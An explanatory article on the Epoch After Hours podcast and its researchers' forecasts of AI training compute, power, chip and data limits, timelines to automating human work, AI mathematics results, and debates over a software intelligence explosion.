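# Epoch AI's "Epoch After Hours" podcast and its speakers' forecasts of AI progress and automation

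## The podcast, its speakers and their forecast of computing power to 2030

*Epoch After Hours* is a podcast on which researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, give their personal forecasts of the future of artificial intelligence. The institute measures how fast AI is advancing and how much computing hardware, electricity, data and money go into it. Its researchers tend to make bolder forecasts on the podcast than in their published reports. They have forecast how much computing power AI developers will use, when AI will be able to do human jobs, whether it will speed up its own development, and how all this will affect economic growth. The speakers differ by decades on when AI will be able to do human jobs, but they hardly differ on computing power, and their other forecasts build on that one.

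### Episodes and speakers

Epoch AI lists six episodes on the podcast's page. Three are conversations among staff: one about AI in 2030 (January 17, 2025), one about disagreements over the arrival of human-level AI (March 28, 2025) and one that extends the forecasts to 2040 (September 4, 2025). The other three have guests: the economists Phil Trammell (October 2025) and Luis Garicano (December 2025), and the mathematician Daniel Litt (January 2026).

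Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, trained in mathematics and computer science. He speaks in the January 2025 episode with Tamay Besiroglu, who helped to start the institute, and Ege Erdil, then a researcher there, and in the September episode with Yafah Edelman, the head of data and trends. Erdil also debated a colleague, Matthew Barnett, in the March episode. In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett left to found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work and sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training their systems. They made their podcast forecasts before the company launched, but all three now have a business that depends on automation.

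### The 10,000-fold forecast

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. They measure this work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run is the model's training compute. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an August 2024 report from Epoch AI, estimates the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2e25 FLOP, or a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it also takes compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that give the same performance for less compute. Erdil estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a little more than half each year.

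Besiroglu credited growth in training compute with about half of the recent improvement in AI, and algorithms and better data with the rest. He said the compute behind leading systems doubled every 18 to 24 months from about 1950 until the rise of deep learning, in line with Moore's Law for computer chips, and has grown four- or fivefold a year since. Sevilla expected that pace to hold to the end of the decade and to produce a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. That would match the earlier jump to GPT-4 from GPT-2, a rudimentary text generator from 2019, which also took about 10,000 times more compute. At fourfold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about six and a half years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that leads to late 2029, which is consistent with his forecast.

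The method is to find a trend that is straight on a logarithmic chart and extend it. Erdil traced it to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated how much computation the human visual cortex performs and used Moore's Law to project when consumer hardware would match it. Moravec's answer was between 2010 and 2020, about when computers did learn to recognize objects. Erdil had no "really good answer" for why so many separate forces should add up to a straight line, only the observation that it keeps happening. An extrapolation like this is only as reliable as the argument that nothing will break the trend, and the speakers spent much of the January episode discussing what could break it.

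### Power and chips

Sevilla said that a training run for a model of GPT-4's class draws 15 to 30 megawatts, and 30 megawatts is roughly what 30,000 American households use. He expected a run in 2030 to draw 5 to 15 gigawatts. Power grows far more slowly than compute because chips become more efficient every year and longer runs spread the same work over more time. He estimated that power would grow by a factor of 200 to 250, which gives 3 to 7.5 gigawatts, and he did not explain why his range extends above that.

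In its 2024 report, Epoch AI based its calculation on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needs 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer runs by a factor of three. With this combined 24-fold reduction, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives a figure of about 10 gigawatts.

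It is doubtful that one place can supply that much power. Sevilla thought a 5-gigawatt site was possible but a stretch, since the largest aluminum smelters use about 2 gigawatts. He proposed splitting a training run among data centers in different regions, each with its own source of electricity. The fiber-optic cable to connect them costs little compared with the chips, and his team had calculated that even the delay in sending data between the two American coasts was tolerable. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that one developer's linked sites could have 2 to 45 gigawatts available, with a central estimate of about 8.

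Linked sites look more likely now than they did then. The largest data center under construction in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2028. A run on the forecast scale therefore needs several sites working together, or a single site that nobody has begun to build. There is still time to build one, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026).

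Sevilla called power the most malleable of the limits and worried more about chips, whereas in the 2024 report power is likely to be the first limit reached. Besiroglu guessed that the AI developers and cloud companies had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s between them, and that production had to rise about tenfold; Sevilla had said twentyfold. Nearly all of these chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Besiroglu was reassured by its plans to expand by 30 to 60 percent a year, which he thought would deliver the tenfold rise by the end of the decade. Over five years, only the faster rate would do so, multiplying output by 10.5, while the slower rate would multiply it by 3.7. Each new chip also does more than the last, which helps. He worried that TSMC might doubt that the demand was real, and that the big cloud companies might place their orders too late to persuade it.

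Epoch AI's published estimates leave more room for training runs to grow. In 2024 it expected that by 2030 a single developer could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to one training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The central estimate would be enough for 9e29 FLOP. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI, the world's installed AI computing capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, and a leading training run used only about 2.5 percent of it. Runs can therefore grow faster than total capacity for a while, but if they grow fivefold a year without getting longer, one run would take up all of it in less than five years. The supply of new chips has not sped up enough to change this. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

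### Data

More compute is useful only if developers also have more training data. They get the best results when they increase model size and training data in proportion, and the compute a training run needs is proportional to the product of the two. Compute therefore grows with the square of the data, so 10,000 times as much compute requires 100 times as much data.

Sevilla and Besiroglu found about a quarter of the hundredfold increase in data needed. Developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that Sevilla estimates covers about a fifth of the internet, so fuller crawling could yield five times as much text. Training on the same text several times works almost as well as using fresh text, up to a point, and gives another factor of four or five. Compute grows with the square of the data, so the combined 25-fold increase would support about 600 times the compute.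 The fourfold shortfall in data would make the training run about 16 times smaller than it would be with enough data.

To fill the gap they looked to images, audio and video, and to synthetic data, which AI models generate. Sevilla was lukewarm about video but keen on synthetic data. A model that spends longer on a problem gives better answers, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one, especially in mathematics and programming. A developer can have a model write a hundred solutions, keep the correct ones and train the next model on those. Erdil objected that generating the data may consume the compute that the data is meant to put to use. In the work that followed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, generating the games took about 100 times as much compute as training on them. He still thought the approach could succeed, because a learner gets more from its own practice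 than from watching others, and each piece of this data may be worth far more than a piece of web text.

In a 2024 report, published before this discussion, Epoch AI estimated that text and other media would allow training runs of between 6e28 and 2e32 FLOP, a range so wide that it hardly constrains the forecast. In a second report a year later, after the discussion, Epoch AI thought that developers might use up public human-written text before 2027, but it was less worried about data because of reasoning training, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek needed only tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-provided problems to train its R1 model this way, and the model generated trillions of tokens from them. This gives some support to Sevilla's bet in domains where a computer can check the answer, but Epoch AI left open how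 far the gains spread beyond those domains.

### Delays, failures and cost

Erdil had studied a limit that few people outside the AI companies had considered. Training steps must run in order, because each starts from the result of the one before. Feeding more examples into each step helps until the extra examples add nothing new. Larger models need more steps, but a training run cannot last much beyond six months or a year. Each step must therefore get shorter, until signals take longer to pass between chips than the chips spend computing. Better hardware is unlikely to help much, because these delays have barely improved and memory access has sped up by only about 30 percent in two decades.

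Erdil expected developers to reach about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before their chips became much less efficient. In 2024, Epoch AI had put the ceiling at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, at least 150,000 times GPT-4's compute. The two estimates are compatible because Erdil's is for the point where efficiency starts to fall sharply, and Epoch AI's is for the point where training can no longer finish in the time available. Still, by Erdil's estimate, the compute forecast for 2030 is about the most developers could use before that loss of efficiency.

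Erdil was much less worried about hardware failures. He estimated from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 that one failure occurs for every 50,000 hours of chip time, so a cluster of 50,000 chips has about one an hour. Meta dealt with failures by regularly saving the state of the training run to remote storage, automatically replacing the faulty machine and resuming the run. Erdil calculated that this method works up to about 70 million chips, beyond which failures come faster than the system can save and recover. If the chips instead store copies of one another's state, the limit rises to more than 10 billion.

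Erdil thought money could be the most decisive limit. He estimated that one training run in 2030 would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, counting only the share of the cluster's price that the run uses up. Sevilla added that the cluster itself would cost hundreds of billions. *AI in 2030* puts the cluster at about $200 billion but the cost of developing a single model at only billions. The speakers justified the expense by comparing it with the world's wages, about $70 trillion a year, even a small part of which would repay it. Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, and a rule of Edelman's address how much it would be rational to invest. The 2024 report is more cautious than the speakers, covering what is technically feasible and leaving open whether anyone will pay for it. Sevilla gave the same 10,000-fold figure as the report, but as what he expects to happen.

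So far companies have paid for the growth in computing power. In a November 2026 analysis listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*, Josh You put Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and found that it was growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's was growing threefold. But there are signs of financial strain. Isabel Juniewicz reported in June 2026, on the topic page Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw down reserves. Campbell Hutcheson, writing for the institute in August, judged from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

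### The slower path of September 2025

In Epoch AI's September 2025 episode with Sevilla and Edelman, one of the two argued that the fivefold annual growth in training computing power was probably already over. Part of that growth had come from longer training runs, and the speaker saw little reason for developers to lengthen them further. Developers who start a run later can use better chips and algorithms, and a finished model still needs months of work before it is a product. The speaker considered three to six months reasonable for a run. Without further increases in run length, growth would be 2.5- to 3-fold a year.

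The other speaker objected that companies were building giant clusters precisely to train giant models. But this speaker moved somewhat toward the slower view because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used only about 80,000 chips to train its Grok 3 model when its Memphis cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000. Developers could keep up the fivefold pace for a couple of years by using whole clusters for a single training run, but neither speaker expected them to.

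The lower rate is consistent with the institute's other findings. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Without that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, growth of four to five times a year would be 2.5 to 2.9 times.

Yet the two speakers expected a run of 1e29 FLOP by the end of the decade, which they described as a thousand times the compute of current runs. A thousandfold rise in five years requires fourfold growth a year, and they had just argued that growth would be slower. The forecast can still fit slower growth if the count starts from a larger run. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. That is five times the 1e26 FLOP implied by the speakers' "thousand times".

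| Growth per year | Growth over five years | Result from 1e26 FLOP | Result from 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3,125 times | 3.1e29 | 1.6e30 |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 2.4e28 | 1.2e29 |
| 2.5-fold | 98 times | 9.8e27 | 4.9e28 |

Starting from Grok 4, threefold annual growth passes 1e29 FLOP by mid-2030, and 2.5-fold growth reaches about half that. Starting from a more typical large model of the time, both fall well short. *AI in 2030*, published in the same month, also gives 1e29 FLOP and a thousandfold rise, but it keeps growth at four to five times a year, even though it notes that the length of leading training runs seemed to have settled at about two months. Epoch AI therefore reached the same figure from conflicting growth assumptions. That figure is also half of January's, which was 10,000 times GPT-4, or 2e29 FLOP.

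### The record in late 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI still put the growth of training compute since 2020 at fivefold a year. That is a six-year average, so it would hide any recent slowdown. Grok 4 still held the record for a single training run in the institute's September 2026 summary, more than a year after its release. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4's release, it would have been near 4e27 FLOP by November. Perhaps nobody has trained a model that large, but secrecy is at least as good an explanation. Developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, and Epoch AI has had to infer the compute of some models from their test scores.

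Data centers are easier to observe, and Epoch AI tracks them by satellite. At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and the power of its computing equipment at 1,246 megawatts. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the whole site ran at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, it would perform about 5e27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total and a twentieth of the 2030 forecast.

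Meta's Hyperion, due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, is the largest future record holder on the institute's list. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the computing power of the largest site would double about every ten months, slower than the seven months that Epoch AI measured between August 2024 and June 2026. At the slower pace, a single site could complete a 1e29 FLOP training run in 100 days starting around the middle of 2030, or in the second half of 2029 if developers train at 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed of the chips. January's figure of 2e29 FLOP would be possible ten months later in either case. These dates assume that the owner gives the entire site to one run. A developer who links several sites could train at these scales sooner.

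## When AI could do human jobs: the speakers' dates and reasons

The speakers' dates for AI that can do human jobs are hard to compare because the speakers answered different questions. Erdil and Besiroglu gave dates for AI that can do all remote work, meaning every task a person can do entirely through a computer. Barnett was thinking of the abilities AI would need for the economy to grow by 30 percent a year. Sevilla and Edelman discussed full cognitive automation, meaning AI that can do every mental task a human does at no greater cost.

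| Speaker | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | November 2023 | All remote work | About 40 years away |
| Erdil | March 2025 | All remote work | About 30 years away |
| Erdil | March 2025 | AI on a par with the human brain | About 15% likely by 2030 |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Abilities needed for 30% annual growth | 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less |
| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote work | About 20 years away, around 2045 |
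| Besiroglu | April 2025 | All remote work | About five years before Erdil's date |
| Sevilla or Edelman | September 2025 | Full cognitive automation | 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050 |
| The other of the two | September 2025 | Full cognitive automation | Most likely 2034, with a median perhaps a decade later |

The first four forecasts come from Epoch AI's March 2025 episode, in which Erdil also recalled his 2023 figure. The April forecasts come from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and from Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). The last two come from the September episode, and Epoch AI's transcript does not label its speakers.

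Part of the gap arises because the 2034 date is a mode, the single most likely outcome, rather than a median, the date that the event is as likely to come before as after. The speaker's median is later because the speaker saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. A median a decade later would be about 2044, a year from Erdil's. Erdil had changed his own date by ten years within weeks, and his essay does not explain why.

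### Why Erdil expects it to take decades

Erdil's argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people do without thinking are often harder to automate than tasks they find difficult. Computers could multiply 100-digit numbers long before any robot could pick up a cup. The usual explanation is that evolution has had far longer to refine movement, perception and the pursuit of goals than to improve our ability to use advanced language or play chess. Besiroglu told Patel that advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old and chess much younger.

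Erdil drew from this the rule of thumb that if people hardly differ in their ability at a task, evolution has probably optimized them for it, and it will be difficult to build AI that matches them. People differ widely at chess. A middling club player has a rating of about 1200 and a world champion about 2800, and chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power to get from one level to the other, counting improvements in software. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use, so natural selection cannot have done much to fit them for chess. People differ far less at sprinting or handling objects. Barnett's example was assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do and some do a little faster. Erdil accepted that the rule has exceptions.

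Erdil thought the most important ability was agency, which means carrying out a plan over time and adapting it when circumstances change. Anthropic's model Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, even though it had been trained on enough walkthroughs to advise a stuck player. Erdil said that when something unexpected happens in a game, models often conclude that the game is broken.

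He also described two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who looks for the limits of language models. In one, a model has to find a password in one of several numbered files and pays a dollar for each command. It is told that if a file it opens is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too, so the password must be in the last file. The models opened files at random. In the other, the password is worth $3 and could be in any of ten files, and opening a file costs $1. A search takes five or six tries on average, so the best choice is not to play. The models usually played and lost money. Barnett expected such failures to disappear within a few years, but Erdil thought they would last longer.

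Erdil had no trend in agency that he could extend. Patel offered one from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling every seven months. At that rate, by 2030 AI would complete tasks that take a person a month or even a year. Erdil answered that METR's tasks have to be compact and self-contained, with a clear measure of success, and that real work is rarely like that.

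He also did not think that more compute would be enough. He estimated that a human brain uses about 1e24 FLOP to learn and 1e15 FLOP a second to run. Until about 2022, one could say that AI fell short because developers had not yet trained models with as much compute as the brain uses to learn. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that amount, so the remaining gap must lie in methods or data.

Without a trend to use, he considered how much useful computation evolution could have needed to produce human abilities, and spread his probabilities widely over the answer. In some cases, even 1e30 FLOP is too little. In others, the obstacle is real-world data, which evolution had billions of years to gather and developers must pay for. These cases pushed his median out by decades. He still considered the next five years the most likely five-year period for a breakthrough, because compute would never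 again grow so fast. He put the chance of matching the human brain by 2030 at 20 to 25 percent if compute matters most, and at 15 percent after allowing for the possibility that it doesn't.

### How many abilities are left

Barnett agreed with most of these criticisms of current models but still expected developers to overcome them. He thought AI had been mastering whole domains one after another: games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, then mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four remained, such as agency and robotics, another 10 to 15 years might be enough.

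Erdil replied that the three domains had taken nine orders of magnitude of compute, a billionfold increase. He said developers could add little more than three orders of magnitude before the end of the decade. That might bring one more domain, which he guessed would not be agency. After that, he said, growth in compute would slow.

The dispute is therefore partly about compute. If each domain takes three orders of magnitude more compute and three domains are left, AI needs nine more orders of magnitude. At the fivefold annual growth of recent years, that would take 13 years, close to Barnett's date. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the low end of the slower path that the institute's researchers described in September 2025, it would take 23 years, closer to Erdil's date.

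Both men also saw that counting domains is unreliable. Erdil pointed out that someone in 2010 could have said that only one or two problems were left. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used to ask models what happens when one object is placed on another and then moved. Models learned to answer such questions, but the economy did not change much. Other gaps that nobody had been paying attention to then became the obstacle. Barnett had a good answer to part of this, which Erdil accepted: if a job needs every ability at once, AI will have little effect until the last one arrives and a large effect soon afterward.

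They disagreed less about how to make models act as agents. Erdil thought there was a more than 80 percent chance that training existing models on a trillion tokens of examples of models making and carrying out plans would make them competent agents, but nobody has such data. Barnett suggested first training models on recordings of people at work, then letting the models practice and training them on their successful attempts. Erdil called this the most promising route. Barnett was more hopeful, mainly because he expected skills learned in one kind of task to carry over to others, as they had in language.

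The September speaker who chose 2034 used a similar method. The speaker expected that by 2030 a training run a thousand times larger than those of 2025 would solve open scientific problems and write all code. Some tasks would remain difficult because evolution has prepared humans well for them, such as staying coherent and keeping track of a strategic situation. The speaker guessed that these would take half as many orders of magnitude as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or another hundredfold increase, which would arrive by about 2034 because construction would be slower. This argument also relies on Moravec's paradox but makes a much smaller allowance for it than Erdil does, since by his count a hundredfold increase is not enough for even one new domain. The speaker called the estimate very crude, and the one who chose 2035 reported putting in about as much effort.

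### Erdil's calculation from revenue

In his essay, Erdil based his forecast on revenue instead. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of American wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, and took the resulting $20 trillion as the revenue AI would earn once it did all remote work. He chose Nvidia's revenue as the trend to follow because the company publishes it every quarter and sells chips to nearly the whole industry.

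If that revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil gave about a 30 percent chance that AI would do all remote work within ten years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. Nvidia's sales had been growing linearly since early 2023, with the annual rate rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which he thought far too pessimistic. His forecast fell between these two projections, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubled.

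He checked the result against the computing power of human brains. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, but they translate only about a thousand times faster and are less than ten times faster at tasks that require agency. He concluded that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaced. He estimated that the world's eight billion brains together perform around 1e25 FLOP a second. Nvidia's data center chips could perform 4e21 at the end of 2024, about one two-thousandth as much. He calculated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy ten times the brains' total.

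The date Erdil drew from this check depends on growth in AI computing capacity slowing down. If installed capacity kept growing 2.3-fold a year, as it was in 2025, it would grow two-thousandfold in just over nine years and match human brains in early 2034, earlier than his date.

### The tests: revenue and games

Revenue had also changed Erdil's views the most by March 2025. In November 2023, he expected AI companies to take about ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. By the time of the podcast, OpenAI alone was on track for $12 billion in 2025, triple its 2024 revenue, and he thought $100 billion by 2029 was plausible. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had reached the bottom of his 2023 range after about two years, with revenue running at $30.5 billion a year in December 2025, according to the forecasting group Sage.

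Nvidia's growth has not slowed either. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the company had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Over the previous year, its annualized revenue had risen by an average of about $59 billion each quarter, three times as fast as on Erdil's straight line. If sales kept doubling every year, they would reach his $20 trillion in 2032, so for now Nvidia is on the path he considered too fast to last. But its sales measure what companies invest in the hope of future earnings. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if OpenAI's own revenue reached $500 billion, and no AI developer is near that.

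Erdil said that competence at Pokémon would change his views more than revenue would, especially if the model had no walkthrough for the game. Besiroglu's version of the test was for the model to download a newly released game and finish it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, with the help of software written by an outside engineer. That was quick progress, but walkthroughs of *Pokémon Blue* are widely available, so it meets only the easier form of the test.

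Evidence from paid work bears more directly on the two men's question. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. This supports Erdil, though it dates from April 2026 and several stronger models have come out since. The same article cites evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, so a low score is a poor guide to how long AI will take to master the remaining projects.

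### Mathematics and code

One of the September speakers thought that people might no longer write any code by 2030. The other expected experienced engineers to keep reviewing what AI wrote, since companies would be nervous about software that nobody understood. The first replied that reviewing code better than one's own would soon seem pointless. The evidence so far partly supports both speakers. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes.

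Sevilla predicted that by 2030 AI would have done most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians guiding it. Edelman, who is not a mathematician, would not have been surprised if that problem were the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Sevilla's prediction came true within a year. In July 2026, mathematicians learned that AI had helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, called the result amazing but added that a counterexample is not a grand theory. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.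 Alpöge and Claude divided the work almost exactly as Sevilla had described. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had expected much slower progress. In Epoch AI's January 2026 episode, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he gave a 15 percent chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. He also predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without human help in that time. The proof came ten months later, but with Alpöge's guidance, so Litt's second prediction still stands.

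His reasons were similar to Erdil's. A person who lacks a needed result has to do a lot of reasoning to realize that it might exist and then prove it, while a model that has memorized the literature already has the result. The same question therefore tests reasoning in a person but mostly knowledge in a model. A person who matched the models' scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, would probably be a very successful researcher. Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's work on benchmarks, had some evidence for this. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems had rated how much creativity each one demanded, and the ratings did not correlate with how well Google's Gemini did.

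Erdil's dates barely changed when models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about half the time he had expected. Few people can do advanced mathematics, and evolution never selected for it, so by his rule it should be among the easier abilities to automate. It is also a small part of the economy. Science needs mathematics, but it also needs hundreds of other things, which would remain bottlenecks if only mathematics were automated.

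By that reasoning, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of when AI will do ordinary office work, but it does weaken some of the supporting claims. Erdil and Litt had both complained that models never came up with an interesting new concept, and Litt expected any proof of the hypothesis to require objects and theories that did not yet exist. He also thought that the main obstacle to models doing good research, as in every other job, was that they could not do a task that takes a person six months. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it is hard to see how models could produce work on that scale if they were generally unable to sustain long tasks.

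The automatic checking may explain how that was possible, because a model that learns at once whether each step is right can correct itself and carry on. Good tests give the same feedback in software, where Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar advance. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at programming jobs that take a person years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. Most office work has no such check, so Erdil's objection to METR's tasks still applies, but to a smaller share of work than in 2025.

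It also applies to most benchmarks. Barnett had pointed to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which models went from little better than guessing to beating experts within about a year. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) agrees that models have exhausted tests of this type, which consist of text, are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours at most. In a later episode, *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the researchers discussed how most new benchmarks last only months and the best a year or two. Fast-rising scores were Barnett's best evidence, but they come from the kind of task that Erdil considered least informative. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) goes further and argues that benchmarks are a flawed way to predict automation, even OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts helped build from realistic work tasks.

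### How the forecasts have moved

Barnett asked Erdil why, if each revision brought his forecast date closer, he did not make the whole change at once. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Erdil replied that he had not revised his date often enough to show a bias.

Besiroglu has become more cautious about AI's progress in mathematics. In March 2025 he bet Litt that by 2030 AI would be able to write papers unaided that were as good as the best few papers of 2025, at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Litt gave him three-to-one odds. By January 2026, according to Burnham, each had moved toward the other's view. A month later Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

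FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the dates that 15 forecasters and forecasting groups, including Erdil and Besiroglu, have given since 2023. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, though Besiroglu was among the exceptions. Later in 2025, several moved their dates further away again. All those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 made them earlier. These revisions came before the results on the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

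## Whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress

If AI could do AI research, it would build better AI, which would then do better research. In a software-only singularity, this loop of software improvements keeps accelerating progress without any new computing hardware. The podcast's speakers base their forecast dates on how fast companies can build data centers, so those dates would be far too late if this happened.

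### The case for a runaway loop

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, automated AI researchers produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Davidson and Houlden explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland based this forecast mainly on an estimate of how long people would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help.

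The research organization Forethought relies more on measured returns to research. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the fact that training a leading model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. After training, the same chips can run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. If each copy matched a top researcher, the developer would have a far larger workforce than any laboratory has today. Forethought estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that this workforce could cut that to a month or two. Each doubling would then let the same chips run twice as many copies.

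Forethought accepts that the first automated researchers may be very inefficient. If a copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But copies would need less time as the software improved. The dispute is over whether the workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

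### Erdil and Barnett's objections

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center." In Epoch AI's March 2025 episode, Erdil and Barnett thought this was a misleading picture of how AI will change the world.

Erdil said that people underestimate how broad a researcher's job is. A model that reasons very well but lacks agency, or loses track of a long project, cannot direct a research program. He thought that by the time AI could do the whole job, it would be close to doing all remote work.

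He also thought that discoveries depend less on individual brilliance than on experiments, tools and the number of things people are trying. Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus at about the same time because astronomy and artillery had raised the questions that led to it. In AI, a type of network called the LSTM was popular in 2014, but transformers have since replaced it almost entirely. Erdil doubted that even a hundred times as many researchers in 2010 could have predicted this. Barnett said that a smart team could have invented the transformer in 2010 if told what kind of design to look for, but that people learned what to look for only by experimenting.

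Adding researchers would therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. The Duke of Wellington supposedly said that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 soldiers, but Erdil pointed out that ten Napoleons in one army would not be worth 400,000. Once there are enough researchers to draw the conclusions that can be drawn from the existing data, another researcher would add little until someone collects more.

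Finally, both men expected most of AI's value to come from its wide use in ordinary work. Biologists earn a tiny share of the world's wages, and Barnett doubted that an AI company would devote most of its chips to biology when it could capture so little of the benefit. This is a good argument about where AI will make money, but it does not rule out the loop, because a company can sell AI to everyone and still run AI researchers on some of its chips. The argument about experiments is more serious, because it applies even if those researchers are excellent.

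Sevilla and Edelman's central claim in Epoch AI's September 2025 episode was that algorithmic progress most likely follows the compute available for experiments, especially large ones. In their view, if growth in compute fell to a tenth of its current speed, algorithmic progress would too. For example, if training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make it go three times as far, the combined gain is 15-fold. At a tenth of both speeds, measured on a logarithmic scale, the combined gain would be about 1.3-fold.

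They called whether experiments need much compute a very important uncertainty. If experiments turned out not to need much, they said, then once AI could do the work of AI scientists, superintelligence would arrive "basically the day afterward", and the ending of *AI 2027* would be roughly right.

### A simple model of the loop

Economists have a standard model of research that shows what each side must believe. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate of S is proportional to

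R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1.

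Forethought worked through one case on each side of that threshold, assuming no duplication (λ = 1) and a first doubling that takes a month.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Days needed if λ/β = 0.7 | Days needed if λ/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
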